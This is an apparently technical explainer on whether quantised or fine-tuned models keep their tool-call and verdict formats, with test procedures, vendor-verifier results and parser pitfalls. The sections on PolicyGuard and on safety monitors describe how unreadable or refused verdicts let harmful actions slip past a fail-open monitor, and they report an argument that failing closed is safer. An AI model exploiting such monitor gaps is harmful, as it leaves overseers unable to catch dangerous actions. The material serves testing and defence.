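| Left out | 582 | 7.6% |
| 153 counted as unchanged | 735 | about 6% |
| 153 counted as changed | 735 | 26.6% |
| All 318 counted as unchanged | 900 | about 5% |
| All 318 counted as changed | 900 | about 40% |

Weng and colleagues report 7.6% and 26.6% as the lower and upper bounds, and the other rows follow from their counts. The true rate could be below 7.6% or above 26.6%, because the lower bound assumes that the missing verdicts would have changed as often as the readable ones, and the upper bound leaves out the 55 cases whose original verdicts were unreadable.

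The choice also determines whether Gemini ranks as more or less reliable than DeepSeek-V3.2. Weng and colleagues combine their test results into a reliability score from 0 to 1. DeepSeek scores 0.28, while Gemini scores 0.41 if they ignore the unreadable verdicts and 0.03 if they count them as changes.

### PolicyGuard's fail-closed rule

Park and colleagues designed PolicyGuard to fail closed. The tool checks a developer's prompt for passwords, personal data, confidential business information and attempts to manipulate the filter before the coding agent receives it. A language model reads the prompt and a plain-language policy, then returns a JSON object with a decision to allow, block or review the prompt.

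The design blocks the prompt if the model takes longer than ten seconds, the service returns an error, the reply isn't valid JSON, or the decision isn't one of the three. Park and colleagues argue that this is the safer choice because a leaked password can't be taken back, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

The PolicyGuard evaluation didn't follow the rule on invalid JSON. With gpt-oss-safeguard-20b as the filter, 93 of 927 replies weren't valid JSON, and a fallback program extracted decisions from them. With those decisions counted, PolicyGuard stopped or sent for review 96.5% of the sensitive prompts and wrongly stopped 3.0% of the harmless ones.

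If invalid replies were equally common for sensitive and harmless prompts, about 56 of the 93 concerned harmless prompts, and blocking all 93 would have raised the false alarm rate from 3.0% to about 13%. The published 3.0% therefore describes a more tolerant system than the one in the design. Developers who copy the design should measure false alarms with the parser they will use.

The same test shows why a team shouldn't choose a monitor only by how reliably it writes valid JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Ministral 8B always wrote valid JSON, but they stopped only 86.4% and 89.7% of the sensitive prompts. The model with less reliable JSON was the better filter when the fallback program was in place. Llama 3.1 8B was worse on both measures, with 84.5% valid JSON and 64.1% of sensitive prompts stopped.

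### Quantised and fine-tuned guards

None of these studies compares a guard's parse failures before and after quantisation or fine-tuning. PolicyGuard's main filter is a specialised model, yet 10.1% of its replies were invalid, so training for this kind of work doesn't guarantee a reliable format. But Park and colleagues didn't test the model it was based on, so the training may have made the format more or less reliable.

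Results from other tasks suggest that the way software reads the verdict will matter more after compression. Choosing between candidates was the most robust format in Wang and Bagci's tests, and it works much like comparing label tokens. They estimate that a compressed model that keeps 90% of its score when choosing keeps about 80% when writing JSON. A quantised guard may therefore be more dependable if the software reads its label probabilities, although the tests used short factual questions, not safety verdicts.

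*The Vulnerability Window* found that quantisation can change the judgement itself, and reading the labels directly wouldn't prevent that. Fine-tuning could also move the verdict later in the output, for example by teaching the guard to write a sentence of reasoning first. The software would then read the wrong position, but a low sum of the label probabilities should reveal the error.

Changes that make a model refuse more often deserve particular care. If a developer steers or fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests and then uses it as a monitor, the model might refuse to judge the actions that most need flagging. In the invented example, if 20 of the verdicts on harmful actions were lost, a fail-open system would stop 72 harmful actions instead of 90, even if the monitor's judgement was as good as before.

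## How can a team test whether a modified model still keeps the format?

A team can test a modified model by giving it and the original the same tasks, through the same software, and finding where calls start to fail. However, a mistake in the chat template or parser can look like damage to the model, and a poor scoring rule can hide real damage or indicate damage that isn't there.

### The test, step by step

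1. Collect tasks from the application itself. Include requests that need no tool, arguments with quotation marks or long text, and every language the users write in.
2. Fix the engine version, chat template, parser, sampling settings and token limit, and write them down.
3. Run the original model twice and the modified model once on every task, with the parser that the application will use.
4. Save the exact prompt, the raw reply with its special tokens, the reason generation stopped and the parser's result.
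5. Record for each task whether the model attempted a call, whether the call parsed, whether it fitted the schema and whether it was correct.
6. Score the saved replies again with a stricter and a more tolerant parser.

The second run of the original shows how much the results vary when nobody has changed the model.

The team needs to define an attempted call in a way that doesn't depend on the parser. If it relies on vLLM's no-tool flag, for example, it will record many broken calls as decisions not to call. The team can find most of these by searching the raw text for the opening tag, or for a tool's name beside its argument names. A person can read the remaining replies that should have contained a call.

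The invented results below are for 1,000 tasks that need one call each.

| Result | Original | Modified model A | Modified model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted a call | 990 | 985 | 985 |
| Parsed | 985 | 882 | 980 |
| Fitted the schema | 980 | 871 | 975 |
| Correct | 900 | 800 | 800 |

A and B have the same final score but different faults. The parser rejects 103 of A's calls, but 92% of its calls that fit the schema are correct, the same share as for the original. Almost all of B's calls fit the schema, but only 82% of those are correct. Constrained decoding or a narrow repair might help A, but neither would do much for B.

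The 92% doesn't prove that A's content is intact, because the calls that failed to parse may have come from harder tasks. The team can read a sample of the broken calls and check whether the function and values were right.

Rescoring the saved replies with a more tolerant parser does the same job on a larger scale. If that raised A's correct calls from 800 to 885, most of the loss would be in the format. The score with the deployed parser shows how the application will behave now, and the tolerant score shows what it might gain from a better parser. The choice of parser can also change which model scores higher, as it did for the 8-bit and 4-bit Llama models whose order depended on whether a calculation counted as a number.

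The team should separately count tool calls on tasks that need no tool, because a model that calls a tool every time would do well in the table above. If the application uses constrained decoding, nearly every complete call will parse whatever the modification did, so the team should also run both models without constrained decoding.

### How many calls are enough?

Suppose a call fails to parse with probability p, and calls are independent. The chance that n calls all parse is:

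```
(1 − p)^n
```

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test with no failures, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n
```

The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. If a model has no failures in 300 calls, we can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 1%. With no failures in 3,000 calls, that bound drops to about 0.1%. The last column shows what each bound would mean for an agent that makes 50 calls without retries.

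| Calls with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | 50-call runs with no parse failure, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | under 1% |
| 300 | 1% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 99.5% |

A test of 300 calls with no failures can't rule out a failure rate that would break 39% of these runs. A few failures raise the upper bound on the failure rate only moderately, to about 0.16% with one failure in 3,000 calls and about 0.26% with three.

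The rule assumes that calls are independent, which repeated prompts are not. Running 300 prompts ten times under greedy decoding gives 3,000 replies but little more information than the first 300. Calls within one conversation also tend to fail together, since one malformed envelope can lead to another. Counting different tasks is therefore safer than counting calls. The bound also covers only requests like those in the test, not deliberate attacks.

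A team needs fewer failures to compare the two models than to measure either model's failure rate precisely, because both models attempt the same tasks. The comparison depends on the tasks that only one model fails. If the modification made no difference, either model would be equally likely to be the one that failed each of these tasks. Suppose the modified model fails six tasks that the original passes, and the original fails none that the modified model passes. The chance of a result this one-sided, in either direction, would then be 2 × 0.5^6, or 3.1%. With five such tasks, it would be 6.3%.

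### Is the fault in the model or the software?

A serving engine can make a good model look broken. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI offers its model Kimi K2 both as downloadable weights and as a paid service. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running Kimi K2 on vLLM with Moonshot's 4,000 test requests.

| Setup | Replies with a tool call | Calls that fitted the schema |
|---|---|---|
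| Moonshot's service | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| vLLM, first attempt | 248 | 218 |
| vLLM, after repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 |

On the first attempt, the model produced 17% as many successful calls as it did on Moonshot's service. The engineer found three causes, all in the chat template or the parser.

The most damaging problem was at the end of the prompt. Kimi's template has an option, `add_generation_prompt`, that adds the tokens that open the model's turn. For security, vLLM passes on only the options that a template function names explicitly, but Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all parameter. vLLM dropped the option without an error, so the prompt ended after the user's message and the model continued the conversation in plain text.

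The engineer found this by applying the template separately and sending the finished prompt straight to the model, which removed most of the failures. The weights were the same both times, so they couldn't have caused the failures that went away.

Another fault affected conversations that already contained a tool call with no accompanying text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template, which expected a string, printed the list into the prompt:

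```
expected:  (nothing)
actual:    [{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]
```

The remaining fault was in the parser. Kimi is supposed to give each call an ID such as `functions.search:2`, but it sometimes wrote `search:2`, particularly when the history contained IDs in that form from another system. The parser split the ID at the full stop to get the tool's name. If there was no full stop, it raised an error and discarded the call, even if the rest of the call was valid. Moonshot's service prevents this by renaming old IDs before the model receives them.

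The final count is uncertain. The results table in vLLM's post lists 1,007 successful calls and 318 errors, but the text gives 971 and 316. The totals differ (1,325 and 1,287), so the counts may come from different runs. The results Moonshot AI published in *K2 Vendor Verifier* also list 1,007 successful calls out of 1,325.

With either figure, the number of successful calls more than quadrupled. But the share of calls that fit the schema fell from 88% to 76%, because the first attempt had produced so few calls. A team that tracked only this percentage would have concluded that the repairs made things worse.

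Some of the remaining errors came from the model itself, which sometimes called tools that appeared in the conversation history but weren't available for the current request. Moonshot's service blocks such calls with constrained decoding, which the engineer's setup lacked. The perfect score of 1,286 therefore reflects both the model and constrained decoding, and a team that runs the model without constrained decoding shouldn't expect to match it.

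vLLM has since closed much of this gap. According to Ubicloud's *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM*, constrained decoding in version 0.31 brings newer Kimi and DeepSeek models to 100% schema accuracy. Blanco (2026), in *vLLM 0.31 llega a 100% de precisión en tool calling*, gives the cloud company's earlier figure for Kimi K2.6 as 92%, with version 0.28. These scores measure whether calls fit the schema, so they don't show how many of the newly valid calls were right.

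A team testing a modified model needs to vary the software as well as the weights. The original maker's service can't run the modified copy, so the team could use a second serving engine with the maker's recommended settings as the reference.

| Which model fails | Where | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both | new setup only | template, parser or engine |
| Modified only | both setups | the modification |
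| Modified only | new setup only | an interaction, such as a faulty low-precision routine |
| Both | both setups | the original model, the prompts or the test |

Software faults can cause most failures, even for recent models. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) tests seven model families on Dynamo, NVIDIA's serving software, and separates software faults from other failures. Kimi K2.6 failed 22 of 36 test requests, and 21 of those failures were software faults. On a later version of Dynamo it failed two, both because the model asked for clarification when it should have used its tools. GPT-OSS 120B failed 14 of 48 requests on each version, and only two of those failures were software faults, so the update couldn't have helped it much.

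NVIDIA's tests also found what the company classifies as a probable parser fault. When an argument contained text that looked like one of Gemma 4 31B's own control markers, the model's call arrived with its database query cut off before that text. Quantisation could produce a similar truncation, so a team could check the raw reply to see whether the model had written the full query.

### Moonshot's two measures for tool calls

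Moonshot turned its test requests into a public tool, now called the Kimi Vendor Verifier, for checking the companies that host its models. It has two measures for tool calls. Trigger similarity measures how closely a host's decisions about whether to call a tool match those of Moonshot's own service on the same requests. Schema accuracy measures whether the calls follow the required schema.

```
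precision       = shared calls / provider's calls
recall          = shared calls / Moonshot's calls
trigger F1      = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
schema accuracy = calls that fit the schema / provider's calls
```

A shared call is a request for which both the provider and Moonshot's service returned a tool call. The repaired vLLM setup returned 1,325 tool calls, with a precision of 81.96% and a recall of 85.24%. That works out to 1,086 shared calls, 239 extra ones and 188 missed ones, for an F1 score of 83.6%.

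That score means the repaired vLLM setup decided when to call a tool about as consistently as Moonshot AI's own service did. Moonshot ran its service several times, and the F1 score averaged 84%, with a low of 82.71%, because the model samples its tokens at random. Moonshot therefore set the pass mark for this model at 80%.

Providers can pass one measure and fail the other. These results for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 date from November 2025, so they illustrate the measures but don't show the providers' current quality.

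| Provider | Trigger F1 | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84% |

Every call from Groq matched its schema, but the F1 score implies that Groq missed about 470 of the 1,274 calls in Moonshot's reference run. Calls from Together came at roughly the right times, but more than a quarter of them were invalid.

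Neither measure covers the last row of the team's table, because the verifier doesn't compare the values with what the user asked for. Agreement with Moonshot's service is also only a proxy for correctness, because that service can make wrong decisions.

EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a public version of the test, packages 2,000 of the requests. It notes that a few of the conversation histories contain malformed JSON, which the program cleans up when it loads them. A team comparing results with another copy of the test should check that both clean the histories, since malformed JSON there may affect the model's output.

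Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes other checks that the company added later. One uses long mathematics answers to reveal quantisation damage that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight graphics cards each. Moonshot also promised to maintain a public leaderboard.

### Results by provider in late 2026

The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, compares hosted copies of six models with reference copies that the company runs itself from the official weights. In tests between 8 October and 4 November 2026, 24 of the 103 hosted copies scored significantly below the reference. For Kimi K3, the successor to K2, 10 of the 12 hosted copies were in line with the reference.

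Several of the shortfalls came from how providers handled tool calls. Two hosts of Muse Spark Open returned booking IDs as numbers when the tool defined them as text, the same kind of mistake as the unquoted Paris postcode in the first section. These hosts scored 49.9% and 50.7% on tool calls, against 59.1% for the reference, but were within two points of the reference on the other tests. Among the hosts of GLM-5.3, one dropped some arguments, another corrupted parameter names, and a third returned objects as text.

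Low precision seems to have done less harm. The three hosts that served GLM-5.3 Flash with four-bit weights all scored in line with the eight-bit reference. Three hosts is a small sample, but their results are a good reason to inspect the parser before blaming quantisation.

A provider that is "in line" with the reference may still have lost some tool-calling ability. Tool calls make up only a third of the index, alongside scientific reasoning and long documents. A 10% drop in the tool-calling score would lower the index by 3.3 points, which is within the average uncertainty of ±4.3 points. A team choosing a host for an agent should check the tool-calling score separately, and preferably run its own tasks.

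### When the test misjudges the model

A strict parser can make a useful model look worthless. Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, trained the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama to label security logs and tested it on 50 of them. The scoring program looked for a field called `THREAT_TYPE`, while the model wrote:

```
Threat Type: SQL Injection
Severity: High
```

The program ignored capitalization but treated an underscore and a space as different, so it found no threat type in any reply and reported 0% accuracy. With a tolerant parser, threat type accuracy on the same replies was 76%. Severity accuracy was 58% with both parsers, because `Severity` differed from the expected name only in capitalization.

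Garware and Zisad correctly attribute the whole 76-point gap to the parser, but the field name may not account for all of it. The tolerant parser also merged detailed labels into broad categories, so that a particular kind of SQL injection counted simply as SQL injection. Garware and Zisad didn't score the replies with only the field name fixed, or measure how often the tolerant parser counted a wrong answer as correct. 0% would be the correct figure for a company whose security software used the strict parser, since the software would never receive a threat type.

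This kind of error also affects large comparisons of models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and the answer, then extracted the answer with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, extraction failed on over 60% of replies from Llama-3 70B and about 20% from Qwen-3 32B. It generally worked better on larger models, but not always.

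The share of unreadable replies differs from the accuracy lost. To get the correct result, the researchers used another model's judgements, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time on a sample.

| Model and task | Total change in accuracy | From unreadable replies | From comparing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B, mathematics | −10.3 | −2.6 | −7.7 |
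| Gemma-3 27B, finding answers in a text | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |

Qwen's unreadable replies lowered its score by only 2.6 points, probably because most of them were wrong anyway. Gemma's replies all parsed, but they lost points because its answers were wordier than the reference. A more tolerant parser would have raised Llama's score but not Gemma's, so a team should count replies in which the parser finds no answer separately from those whose answer doesn't match the reference.

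Lenient scoring can make the opposite mistake by crediting a model with tool calls it never made. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) compared two small Spanish-language security models, VectraYX-600M and VectraYX-1B. The usual test scored them almost the same on tool use, 0.660 and 0.650, but it searched replies for keywords and gave credit when a model merely mentioned a tool in prose.

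Santillana then gave each model prompts from its own training data and required a well-formed call. The call's argument had to be sensible but not an exact copy of the training answer, to rule out memorisation. The smaller model passed all six examples, and the larger one passed none. Where a call should begin, the larger model gave the opening token a probability of 0.0001 or less. Checking this probability takes minutes and can reveal a problem that a few replies might miss.

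The strict check made only six attempts, too few to measure the failure rate. None succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as 39%, by the same rule as for parse failures. In a test on all 269 training examples, the larger model produced a well-formed call 10.0% of the time. Extra training raised this to 95.9%, but the model then reproduced its training answers almost word for word. It passed 53.6% of 238 prompts about unfamiliar cases.

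Even that improvement had a drawback, because the retrained model often called tools when no call was needed. A test made up only of requests for tools would not detect this. Santillana also tried prompts that mentioned a software vulnerability or a shell command but needed no call. The retrained model correctly held back on only 17% of them, and the smaller model on 9%. Strict tests can also give wrong results. Santillana discarded an earlier result of zero passes in eight after finding that the program that produced it was broken.

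A team can catch many such errors by running its parser and scoring program on a few hand-written replies before any model is involved.

| Control reply | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A valid call | a call |
| A valid call with a quotation mark or a closing tag inside an argument | a call, with the text intact |
| A sentence that mentions a tool by name | no call |
| A call that breaks off in the middle of an argument | a parse failure |
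| A call with a space for an underscore in a field name | a failure if strict, a call if tolerant |

The third row would have revealed the fault in Santillana's usual test, and the last row would have revealed the fault in the log-labelling test. Afterwards, someone should read perhaps 50 replies that the program accepted and 50 that it rejected, because hand-written examples cover only the mistakes someone anticipated.

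### What to watch after deployment

Live traffic contains requests that no test set covers, so the team should keep counting failures once the model is in use. The most useful counts are parse failures, calls that don't fit the schema, calls to tools that don't exist, replies cut off by the token limit, and ordinary text that contains a tool-call tag. The team should also count repairs and retries separately, because otherwise they will hide a rising failure rate until they can no longer fix all the failures. For a monitor, the team should count missing verdicts, separately for harmful and harmless cases where the team knows which is which.

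Splitting the counts by tool, language and reply length helps reveal failures concentrated in one group. If 2% of requests are in Dutch and half of those fail, they add only one percentage point to the overall failure rate.

The threshold for an alarm on failed calls should allow for chance. If an application makes 10,000 calls a day and 0.1% normally fail, the team should expect about 10 failures a day. Chance alone would produce 20 or more on roughly one day in 290, so when that many occur, it is worth reading the raw replies. The threshold should be higher if failures tend to cluster in a few conversations.

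Live counts can't show whether a model has stopped calling tools when it should, because nobody has labelled which live requests need a tool. To check this, the team can rerun a fixed set of tasks every day and compare the four results with the previous day's.

A team should rerun the full test after any change to the weights, such as a new precision, more fine-tuning or a different pruning level, and after adding a steering vector or changing its strength. Software changes also call for a rerun, even when they aren't supposed to affect the output. One example is speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the main model checks them, to save time. In *Bug Report*, the user bencswong2 found that Kimi K2.6 often wrote truncated JSON with this feature switched on in vLLM. The previous Kimi model, with its own draft model, worked on the same software and hardware. This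 is one user's report, but teams should make the same kind of comparison.

Teams also need to test after updating the template, engine, parser or grammar library, or changing the tools, token limit or sampling settings. A new model in the same family may need a different parser. For example, the launch command in vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) selects one written for that model. Teams that use a hosted model may not learn of a change, which is another reason to rerun the fixed tasks.

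For a small software update, 300 varied tasks will reveal a large fault such as the missing option in Kimi's template. A change to the weights is worth testing on 3,000 or more tasks if the agent makes long series of calls. The team should also keep the original model's saved replies, because that model may become unavailable. According to TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models by the end of December*, Moonshot plans to withdraw the K2 models from its service at the end of 2026, after which nobody can run new comparisons against them there.
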